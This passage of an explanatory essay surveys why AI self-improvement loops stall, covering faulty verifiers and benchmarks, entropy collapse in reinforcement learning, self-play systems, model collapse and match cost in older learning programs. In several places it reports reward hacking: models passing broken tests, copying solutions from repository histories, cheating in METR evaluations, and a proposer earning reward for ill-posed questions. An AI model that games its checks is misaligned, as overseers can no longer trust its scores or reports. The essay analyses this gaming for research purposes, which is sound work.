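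Without the outside check, the amount of text that changed between versions fell by 55% from the early revisions to the later ones, and accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or declined slightly. After the check, the amount of change rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that one check gets a loop progressing again, but a model will naturally rewrite more after receiving new information, and the 28% doesn't measure whether the text became more correct.

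The instruction to improve answers without adding new information may also have contributed to the decline. The accuracy result is therefore more informative than the figures on textual change. It agrees with earlier work in which language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, but it comes from small models released in 2024, and DeVilling leaves open whether larger models would do better.

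Self-assessment is sometimes useful. Chen and colleagues describe Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions that have no answer key, checks its own solutions, and trains on those it accepts. This improved its results in mathematics, science and programming. One likely explanation is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model that struggles to factor 8,633 may easily multiply 89 by 97. In such cases, the model can check its answers fairly reliably. Where checking is as hard as solving, as with many questions of fact, the model is likely to repeat its original error when it checks its answer.

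### When the specification is wrong

A verifier keeps a model from simply confirming its own answers, because the verifier's result does not depend on the model's confidence. But a person still has to decide what the verifier checks, and mistakes in that decision can go unnoticed for years.

SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a good example. It contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, each reviewed by people. The model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on the set, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used problems from it to choose which versions of its agent to keep.

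*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on some of its problems or solutions. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to the website Useful Machines, 59.4% of these had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected working programs.

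That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. An audit of failures tends to catch tests that are too strict, as it did here, but miss tests that are too lenient, because those usually turn up among a model's successes.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation later in the year, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to taking the tasks from real software projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the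 projects' recorded histories.

The best scores on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to the news site NeuronFeed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may pass them because a test is too lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the solution. A loop that used these tasks as rewards would reinforce whichever of these led to a pass.

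AI agents helped with the audit, but they flagged only 4.1% of the tasks as having tests that covered too little, while human reviewers judged that 9.4% did. If agents are also less thorough than people elsewhere, a loop that audits its own tests will tend to miss the faults that let wrong programs through.

People also have to decide how to count an attempt that passes by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the model's behaviour was the same in both cases.

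Verifiable rewards have therefore moved much of the old problem into the design of the verifier. A model that can't alter the scorer can't add its own name to a list of discoverers the way H59 did, but it can still exploit any gap between what the verifier checks and what its designers wanted, much as Eurisko did with its crews of 101. This is often an improvement, because engineers can read a faulty test and fix it. But stronger models are also better at finding gaps, so a test suite that was good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

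### Concepts that prove useful only later

Some evaluations come too late to guide a self-improvement loop. Cao and Yang argue that current models rarely create new concepts on their own. The counterpart to this problem is the difficulty of deciding whether to keep a new concept, which they call the verifier gap. They give two reasons for this gap.

The simpler reason is delay. A drug company knows what would count as success for a new drug but may need years of trials to find out whether it has succeeded, and it can take many tasks to find out whether a concept is useful. If an abstraction helps with one task in 50, a loop that deletes everything it hasn't used in 20 tasks has about a 67% chance of deleting it before it has helped once. AM's concept of primes began with a Worth of only 100, and a stricter program might have dropped it before finding the connection with square numbers.

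Waiting longer would solve this problem, though it would leave a larger library to search. It would not solve the other problem Cao and Yang describe, in which the current evaluator can't detect a concept's value. It may be impossible to state the tasks that would show that value until the concept exists. A fixed set of tests can't include those tasks, so the concept will look useless however long the loop keeps it.

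Cao and Yang are right that a fixed list of tasks can miss the value of a new concept, but it doesn't follow that the standard of success has to change. In the 16th century, mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. Applying it to $x^3 = 15x + 4$ required taking the square root of −121, which made no sense to most of them. Rafael Bombelli worked out rules for calculating with such roots and showed that the formula gives $x = 4$. Even someone who doubted the new numbers could confirm this result by the old standard of ordinary arithmetic, since $4^3$ and $15 \times 4 + 4$ are both 64.

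A broad and permanent standard, such as predicting measurements or solving equations, may therefore be enough to reward many new concepts, as long as the loop keeps getting new problems. Cao and Yang's argument is more convincing for concepts such as rights or markets, which changed what people wanted as well as what they could do.

Their suggested remedy is to maintain a varied population of explorers that preserve seemingly useless ideas, as curious scientists do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does this on a small scale by keeping agents that score worse than their parents. But no loop can keep everything, so it still needs some way to estimate which unproven ideas are worth keeping.

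### Evaluators that change with the agent

Another response is to let the evaluator improve too. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier self-improving agents were designed on the assumption that a fixed test would remain valid as the agents got better. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine instead evolves its evaluators together with its agents. Other systems have research agents strengthen the scoring guides for their own reports, or train a model to be a better verifier.

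Once an agent passes every test in a fixed evaluator, the tests can't distinguish a better version from a worse one. A fixed evaluator can also be accurate and still reward the wrong thing, a failure that Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in. In one study they cite, agents working with simulated physics reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. An evaluator that checked only the answer would have kept rewarding them.

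But if the evaluator can change, it may come to reward whatever the agent already does, and both can then appear to succeed. Judging whether a new evaluator is better than the old one therefore requires a criterion other than the agent's score. Chen and colleagues' description of the Red Queen Gödel Machine leaves that criterion open, so co-evolution of the agent and evaluator is not enough to show that the system has escaped the problem. They regard it as an open question whether training a verifier this way escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

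Self-play in Go shows how an evaluator can change safely, because the opponents get stronger while the rules for winning stay fixed. Programs and tests that evolve together have a less reliable check. CoSPlay, a system that uses programs and tests to find faults in each other, can run a program against a test. If the test fails, at least one of them is wrong, but a pass doesn't show that both are right. Both may be based on the same misreading of the task, such as taking "the largest file" to mean the one with the longest name.

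When neither rules nor execution can determine whether a result is good, evaluation usually relies on human judgment. In Eurisko's case, Lenat regularly removed heuristics that he considered bad. A modern loop could keep a set of cases that people have already judged and accept a new evaluator only if it agrees with those judgments more often than the old one did.

A set of human-judged cases becomes less reliable as the loop reuses it to compare evaluators. Suppose an evaluator agrees with people 80% of the time overall. On a set of 400 cases, chance will usually put its score somewhere between 76% and 84%. If the loop tries 100 different but equally good evaluators, the best will score about 85%, and the loop will record a five-point improvement that doesn't exist. Testing on fresh cases would expose the mistake, but people have to keep supplying them for as long as the evaluators keep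 changing.

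## Running out of new things to try

A self-improvement loop also needs a supply of candidates worth evaluating. AM, Eurisko and many recent training runs improved quickly at first and then slowed down, but not all of them ran out of things to try. AM still had hundreds of tasks waiting when it stopped, while a language model can give nearly the same answer each time it attempts a problem after reinforcement learning. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the other.

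### AM's unfinished agenda

According to Lenat, a typical run of AM covered about 200 tasks in an hour of computing time. By then the 115 starting concepts had grown to about 300 and the computer had run out of memory, but many tasks remained on the agenda. AM's concepts had roughly 4,000 blank slots at any moment. At 18 seconds a task, filling them all would have taken 20 hours, even if AM had created no more concepts.

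Lenat considered about 130 of AM's 200 or so new concepts acceptable, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". AM also spent time on trivial concepts such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2.

AM began to decline before it ran out of memory. Lenat's summary of its best run lists 256 tasks. AM conjectured unique factorization at task 181 and Goldbach's conjecture at task 198. At task 215, it was studying multiplication by 0 and found that the result always seemed to be 0. It then applied Compose, an operation that chains two others together, to Compose itself, and spent 21 tasks in a row on the useless operations this produced. But the last task on the list still led to a roundabout definition of prime pairs, such as 11 and 13.

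Lenat blamed AM's heuristics. AM looked for relevant ones by starting at the concept it was working on and moving up to more general concepts. The concepts it had created had few heuristics attached, so it had to work on numbers with heuristics meant for objects of any kind. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, adds that the more general heuristics were weaker and slower. He also reports that AM's number theory stopped advancing because it never mastered ideas such as remainders, exponentiation and one number being greater than another.

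AM therefore accumulated concepts but not methods. Chen and colleagues mention a similar finding, called "scientific amnesia", about current AI research systems. The systems' behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next, but their knowledge of method does not build up.

AM's ratings were still useful. A concept's Worth fell slowly with time unless AM found something interesting about it, so AM spent an average of only 1.5 tasks on each loser, about half as many as on each winner. Lenat tested how much AM depended on the ratings by changing how it used them. When AM picked at random from its 20 best tasks, discoveries took about three times as long. When it picked at random from the whole agenda, with no minimum rating and every starting Worth set to 200, they took at least a hundred times as long. In another test, Lenat held every Worth at 200 throughout the run, and AM fell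 further and further behind its normal pace because the number of possible tasks grew much faster than the number of concepts.

AM had too many candidates and became worse at choosing among them. More memory would have let it continue, but the share of good ideas would probably have fallen.

### Eurisko's shrinking agenda

AM also changed topics too readily. Work on a topic often goes through a dull stretch before the next discovery, and during that stretch AM would switch to a topic with higher-rated tasks. Lenat therefore gave a small bonus to tasks related to the current topic. He also needed a rule with nearly the opposite effect, to stop AM from repeating the same kind of step for too long.

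Eurisko had a separate agenda for each topic. Lenat reasoned that a program that left every topic as soon as progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Eurisko began with eight topics and stayed with one for minutes or, on rare occasions, days. Unlike AM, which kept a task's original rating, Eurisko also rechecked the reasons for its top task before starting it, since a reason such as "few examples are known" might have stopped being true while the task waited. Rechecking often lowered the rating and almost never raised it.

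Eurisko's heuristics could split an agenda that had grown too large or merge one that had become too small into another. In one run, Eurisko split its Games agenda into one for the Traveller wargame and one for all other games. As Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller, that agenda shrank, and days later Eurisko merged it back into Games.

This is closer than AM's decline to running out of ideas in the ordinary sense. Eurisko's heuristics had stopped producing new ways to look for better fleets, though better fleets may still have existed. Eurisko could at least detect this and move on, whereas AM moved on only when some other task happened to have a higher rating.

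### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

A language model has no agenda, and its supply of candidates is whatever it is likely to write. Researchers measure how varied that is with policy entropy, where "policy" means the model's probabilities for its next token. If $c_t$ is the text before position $t$, the entropy averaged over $N$ positions is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid c_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid c_t),$$

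where the inner sum runs over all possible tokens $v$. A position where two tokens each have a probability of 50% contributes 0.69. If the split is 99 to 1, the position contributes only 0.06.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy even when it treats all correct answers alike. Suppose a model has three approaches to a problem, two of which work. The table shows the effect of one large training step, averaged over the answers the model might sample.

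| Approach | Result | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 60% | 71% |
| B | Correct | 30% | 26% |
| C | Wrong | 10% | 3% |

The average reward is 0.9, so each sample of A or B scores 0.1 above average and each sample of C scores 0.9 below. But the model samples A twice as often as B, so training reinforces A twice as strongly. B's share of the samples falls even though all its answers earned full reward. The entropy over the three approaches falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

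Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the general rule. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \pi(y)\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A(y)$ is how far the reward for choice $y$ lies above the average. The covariance is positive when the model's likelier choices also tend to earn more, and entropy then falls. If C had been the only correct approach in the example, training would have raised entropy at first. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, presumably because a pretrained model that can learn from a problem at all often already leans towards the right steps.

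### A price for each point of accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and took no measures to preserve entropy. About three-quarters of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with about three-quarters of the fall in entropy. The relation between test performance $R$ and entropy fitted a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

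The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of $b-a$.

With the illustrative values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, performance is about 34% at an entropy of 0.6. Lowering entropy to 0.3 raises performance to 43%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 48%. The ceiling is 50%, so a model at 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain, however long training continues. At the ceiling, the model would give the same answer every time, so pass@k would be no higher than pass@1.

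The constants hardly changed between several common training algorithms, and the team could estimate them early in a run and use them to predict the final result quite accurately. This is good evidence that most algorithms in use at the time improved models in much the same way. But a fitted curve doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and improvement could both fall because the model has learned what it can from a fixed set of problems.

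A 2025 experiment by Shivam Agarwal and colleagues supports the idea that models trade variety for accuracy. They trained Qwen models only to become more confident in their own outputs, without giving them any correct answers. In some tests, these models did as well as models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. Some apparent learning in the early steps may therefore come from the model more consistently giving the answers it was already most likely to give. This works only if the model is usually right when it is confident, so it may not carry over to harder subjects.

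### Attempts to raise the ceiling

The standard remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Entropy still fell with a small bonus and rose out of control with a large one. A value in between kept entropy steady but gave no better results than other methods.

Restricting updates on only a few tokens worked better. A very small share of tokens had far higher covariance than the rest and accounted for much of the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but penalizes the model for moving far from its previous probabilities on them. When entropy had levelled off under ordinary training, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. Compared with the standard algorithm, the methods improved average scores by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter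 model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On the AIME competition problems, the larger model gained about 15 points.

DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes a different limit. Common algorithms restrict how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens could rise further. This increased the trained model's score on AIME 2024 from 36 to 38.

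Another change to the recipe had a much larger effect, raising DAPO's AIME score from 42 to 50. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, eight samples will all be correct in about 66% of cases, and the problem will then contribute nothing to the update. This happens with more of the problem set as training succeeds. DAPO discards such problems and draws new ones until the batch is full.

Other methods reward novelty directly. In 2025, Tianjian Li and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two answers differ in substance, then multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of its difference from the others. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k in competition mathematics. Adding a novelty bonus to the quality score instead could reward the model for answers that were original but wrong.

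All of these methods have raised the limit, by a couple of points in most comparisons and by about 15 at best, but none has been shown to keep a run improving indefinitely. The limit is also less fundamental than it looks on the curve. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reinforcement learning scales, and found that some changes raised a run's limit while others only made the run reach it sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated limit from 52% to 61%, so numerical error can explain part of what looks like a shortage of ideas.

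Entropy collapse is only superficially similar to AM's decline. AM generated more and more candidates and became worse at ranking them, whereas under reinforcement learning with a good verifier, the ranking stays accurate but the candidates become more alike. A better evaluator would have helped AM a great deal, but it can't restore approach B once the model has stopped producing that approach. The growing share of problems the model can no longer learn from, however, is mechanically similar to Eurisko's Traveller agenda, because in both cases success uses up the tasks that a particular method can learn from.

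### Problems that the model writes for itself

The model can replace those tasks by writing new ones. Three systems from 2025 do this with no outside training problems, and they differ mainly in how they check answers.

Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, has a single model in both roles and uses short Python programs, which the system runs to check each answer. Besides predicting a program's output, the solver may have to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. If the solver's average success on a problem is $\bar r$, the proposer earns

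$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.9 for a problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, and 0.5 for one that the solver gets right half the time. Its reward is highest for problems that are very hard but not impossible.

R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so there is no program to run. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the solver's answers agree with it, the challenger earns

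$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree and falls to 0.2 when nine in ten do. After filtering out questions with too much or too little agreement, R-Zero trains the solver on the rest and begins another round.

Agent0, by Peng Xia and colleagues, keeps this design but lets the solver run Python code. The proposer receives a bonus for problems that make the solver run code. Agent0 also gives less weight to training examples on which the solver's answers disagree, because the majority answer is less reliable there.

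Absolute Zero raised average scores in programming and mathematics by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter one and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. On the kinds of task it practised, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. One of the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 45.4 when only the solver was trained, compared with 46.8 when both were.

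The other two systems report average mathematics scores after each round:

| System and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Agent0, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

The first round produces about 85% of the total gain for the smaller R-Zero model, 76% for the larger one and 66% for Agent0. Three rounds are too few to establish a plateau, and Agent0's third round added slightly more than its second. But if each improvement made the next one easier, gains should grow from round to round.

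One reason for R-Zero's slowdown is that its majority answers become less reliable. When checked with GPT-4o, 79% were correct in the first round but only 63% in the third. The solver was improving, but the challenger was writing harder questions. The challenger can also earn as much reward for a badly worded question as for a hard one. If a question leaves out a necessary fact and the solver splits evenly between two guesses, the challenger earns the maximum reward.

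In both AM and R-Zero, the loop's own progress makes its guidance less reliable. AM's heuristics guided it less well as its concepts moved away from those the heuristics were written for, and R-Zero's majority vote becomes less accurate as its questions move away from what the solver can do reliably. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because running a strange program gives its output just as reliably as running a simple one.

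Absolute Zero did have a different problem in common with AM. It tried having the proposer build new programs on top of earlier ones, but the proposer often wrote a program that merely returned the earlier program's result. AM's chains of Compose were similar, because the rules for making new items permitted an endless series of items with nothing new in them. Lenat's rule against repetitive behaviour and R-Zero's penalty for similar questions both aim to block this, and both work on surface patterns. A proposer can satisfy R-Zero's penalty by rewording a question without changing the mathematics.

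### What keeps self-play going

Wenhao Yu and colleagues observed in late 2025 that self-play of this kind often levels off quickly or gets worse with further training, as errors accumulate and the problems become less varied. Their system, R-Few, adds a small number of human-written problems, between 1% and 5% of a standard training set. The challenger uses these as examples, and the solver also practices on them. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, R-Few scored 3 points higher than R-Zero in mathematics and roughly matched a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

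SPICE, a 2025 system from Meta, draws its questions from documents. The challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The challenger can therefore ask questions whose answers it knows and the solver doesn't, which is rarely possible in R-Zero, where both start as copies of the same model. The documents also keep supplying new subjects. SPICE reports gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

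The system most like AM is the Self-play Theorem Prover, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma published in 2025. It conjectures theorems and then tries to prove them in Lean. The conjecturer starts from a known statement and is rewarded for related conjectures that the prover can prove only occasionally. Repeated training on successful proofs alone had stalled at proving 13.2% of the problems in LeanWorkbook, a large formal dataset, whereas the self-play system proved 28.5%. Unlike AM, it has a way to prove its conjectures and a target to aim them at.

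Each of these systems gets something from outside the model: human examples, documents, or a proof checker and a list of target theorems. This is consistent with a 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, which counts model collapse and diversity collapse among the typical failures of self-improvement and traces them to weak evaluators. Outside input clearly helps, but weak evaluators can't be the whole explanation, because Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse in runs that rewarded verified answers.

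Lin found that accuracy on programming problems rose and then collapsed even though the pass-or-fail reward was correct. This pattern is even harder to blame on errors in the reward, so the fault must lie elsewhere in the loop, such as in the choice of problems or in how training turns rewards into weight changes.

Penghui Qi and colleagues identified one such fault in 2025. To save time, training systems usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the update treats the samples as if they came from a slightly different model. To test whether this matters, the team chose problems that a model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should have reached nearly 100% on these problems, but several standard methods collapsed.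 Switching to a number format with finer steps made training stable. Rounding may not explain what happened in Lin's runs, but the result shows that a loop can be unstable even when its reward is correct.

A binary reward also makes recovery difficult. If accuracy falls to 0.5%, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer about 96% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Practical systems therefore save earlier versions of the weights and return to one when a run fails. AM's decline was milder because nothing it did late in a run damaged the concepts it had already found.

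### Training on a model's own text

The best-known warning about closed loops comes from a simpler process, in which each model learns to imitate the previous model's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace the training data, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

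When each new model learns from the previous model's output, rare expressions disappear first. Suppose an expression appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences generated by the last. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the expression. If it doesn't, a model that copies its sample exactly will never produce the expression, and neither will any later model. Common expressions can therefore take over even though no one has judged them to be better.

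The experiment replaced nearly all of the old data in each round. When the team kept 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens if people keep all the earlier data and add the new output to it. For a simple linear model, let $E$ be the error after training once on real data. After $n$ rounds, the errors are

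$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} \le E\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E.$$

Replacing the data multiplies the error by 10 after 10 rounds and by 100 after 100 rounds, while accumulating it multiplies the error by at most 1.55 and 1.63, respectively. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. When data accumulates, the share of real data still shrinks towards zero, but slowly, at a rate of $1/n$. This agrees with Zenil's later finding that a vanishing share of real data can be harmless if it vanishes slowly enough.

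These results make it unlikely that collapse is inevitable, since old text usually stays on the internet when people add new text. But they don't show that synthetic text is as good as real text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in a 2024 analysis that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also call this model collapse, although their model only stops improving, while Shumailov's models got steadily worse. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using the same term for both results.

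AM had no equivalent of this process, because it added concepts to a store and did not relearn the whole store from a sample of its own output. Here too the parallel is only verbal. AM deleted concepts only when their Worth was low and memory was short, which didn't happen until near the end of a run, so a neglected idea could survive long enough to prove useful. AM studied numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat thought uninteresting at the time, and found a regularity that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published in 1915.

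A verifier can keep errors from accumulating in a loop that trains a model on its own answers, but rare correct answers can still drop out of the sample. To recover them, the loop needs a source other than the current model, such as the original data, an earlier version of the weights or an archive of past solutions.

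## Match cost: whether storing knowledge in weights removes it

A self-improvement loop has to store what it learns in a form it can use quickly. Soar and PRODIGY stored separate rules and had to check which ones applied at each step. The time this took, called match cost, could grow until learning made the programs slower. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights and has no separate rules to test, so it seems to avoid this problem.

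### What it costs to test a rule

The conditions of a rule are patterns with variables. For example, a rule about routes might require that the traveller is at *x*, that *x* connects to *z*, and that *z* connects to *y*. Suppose the traveller is at B, which connects to C, D and E. The matcher begins with one partial match and extends it to three, one for each neighbour. If C and D both connect to A and E connects to nothing, it ends with two complete matches and has built six matches in total, counting the partial ones. In Soar, the time per match was roughly constant, so the number of matches is a good measure of the work.

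Each further condition can multiply that number. On a grid where every point has four neighbours, a rule about routes of six steps can produce $4^6 = 4{,}096$ matches at its last step. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) notes that matching a single rule is NP-hard in the worst case, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the rule grows. A rule's conditions can describe a puzzle, such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour, and the matcher must solve it to find out whether the rule applies.

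PRODIGY's builders recognized early on that a rule could be correct and still not be worth having. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, required the total benefit of applying a rule to exceed the total cost of testing it. Minton expressed this as a formula:

$$\text{utility} = \text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency} - \text{average match cost}.$$

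A rule saves time only when it applies, but the program incurs the match cost every time it tests the rule. Suppose a rule saves 400 milliseconds when it applies, applies to 2% of decisions, and takes 10 milliseconds to test. Its utility is $400 \times 0.02 - 10 = -2$, so it slows the program by 2 milliseconds per decision. It would have to apply to 2.5% of decisions to break even.

A rule's utility also depends on the other rules in the store. If the same rule applied to 5% of decisions, it would save an average of 20 milliseconds per decision and take 10 to match, for a gain of 10. If the program then learned a second rule that avoided the same dead ends and took as long to match, the savings would stay at 20 milliseconds but the match cost would double to 20, leaving no gain. A third such rule would make the program slower than it was before it learned any of them, even though each would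 have been worthwhile alone.

### Slowdowns in PRODIGY and Soar

PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from the example that had produced it and credited that amount each time the rule applied. It measured the match cost directly and dropped the rule if the total cost exceeded the total savings. In a review of Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991), Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept about 20% of its rules. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. This was close to its speed with handwritten rules.

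The result depended on some human help. Minton had arranged the training problems in order of difficulty, because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple examples, and had supplied ways to simplify the rules in each domain. PRODIGY's early estimates of which rules would be useful were also unreliable. In one domain, it initially estimated that 69 rules would be useful, but only 19 were useful in practice.

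PRODIGY's test also ignored interactions between rules. Gratch and DeJong (1992) report that it could therefore choose a set of rules that made the planner up to ten times slower. Their system, COMPOSER, tested candidate rules during problem-solving without letting them affect the search, and calculated how much time each would have saved. It adopted a rule only when the statistical evidence was strong enough, then discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates because the new rule might have changed their value. In one domain where PRODIGY's rules did harm, COMPOSER adopted no rules.

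Another explanation, which Oren Etzioni argued for in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), is that PRODIGY's learning helped on problems where it could explain a success or failure without recursion. A recursive explanation of how to clear a block at the bottom of a stack repeats the same step for every block above it, so the learned rule gets longer as the stack gets taller. Gratch and DeJong tested this idea as a filter for learned rules and found that rules from nonrecursive explanations could also slow the planner down, so recursion can't be the only cause.

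Tambe and colleagues separated two effects of learning in Soar. Chunks reduced the number of actions needed to solve a problem but could increase the matching time per action. The table shows both effects for six of their eight tasks.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed, compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
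| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 7 times | 0.99 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |

On the magic-square task, arranging numbers so that all rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum, five chunks made Soar four times slower. The slowdown came from the work of matching individual chunks, not from how many there were. Chunks this hard to match were rare, and the team found them only in the top four tasks in the table, out of several dozen. But a system that learns without supervision can't tell in advance when it will create one.

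*Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (Kennedy and De Jong, 2003) lists several programs of the period that slowed down within 9, 20, 52 or 100 problems. These slowdowns were strong evidence that learned rules could do more harm than good, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because most of the programs used matchers designed for much smaller sets of rules.

### How far better matching solved the problem

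Tambe and colleagues removed chunks that were slow to match by restricting what a rule could express. Each attribute of an object could have only one value. A point on a grid could have one neighbour to the north and one to the east, but not four entries under "connected to". The matcher then never has to branch, and the work of matching a rule grows only in proportion to the rule's length. But a single general rule about six-step routes must become many specific ones, since there are up to 4,096 sequences of six directions.

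A later approach changed how Soar learned but kept the language the same. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom compared the work of matching a learned rule with that of the original problem-solving. They found that learning discarded information that had kept the original search small. For example, when Soar first solved a grid problem, it had rules for choosing which direction to try. The learning method they studied left those rules out to make the new rule more general, so the matcher explored every direction.

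Their modified method kept this guidance and the structure of the original solution, and merged duplicate partial matches. They proved that matching a learned rule in the situation Soar learned it from never creates more partial matches than the original problem-solving did. On one grid problem, the largest number of matches at a single condition fell from 3,989 to 4. Six-step routes took eight times as long with ordinary learned rules as without learning, and seven-step routes took about eighty times as long. Both took less than half as long with the bounded rules as without learning. Kim and Rosenbloom reported that in their 1996 test on the magic-square task, ordinary learning ran out of memory on the first part of the problem, while the version that preserved the solution's structure made Soar nine times faster.

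The proof does not guarantee that a rule has positive utility. The rule that saves 400 milliseconds and takes 10 to test easily satisfies the bound, but it still slows the program down if it applies to only 2% of decisions. The bound covers the situation that produced the rule, but the program must also test the rule in all the situations where it does not apply.

Doorenbos worked on the slowdown caused by having many such rules. Soar used Rete, Forgy's matching algorithm, which had served systems with up to about a thousand patterns. Rete compiles the rules into a network, tests shared conditions only once, and saves partial matches so it can update them when a fact changes. But matching time still increased in proportion to the number of rules. Much of the extra work went into parts of the network where a match was impossible. If a rule needs a red block and a green block and there is no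 red block, Rete still tries to match every new green block.

Doorenbos's matcher disconnects the test for green blocks until a red block appears, and the test for red blocks when there are no green ones. It can't disconnect both at once, or it would never detect when the rule became applicable. With a version that could disconnect only one of the two tests, two systems learned over 100,000 rules without slowing down much (Doorenbos, 1993, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*). When the matcher could disconnect either test, five of seven systems reached that many rules without slowing down much (Doorenbos, 1994, *Combining Left and Right Unlinking*). In the complete account, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) concludes that the new matcher greatly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in every system tested.

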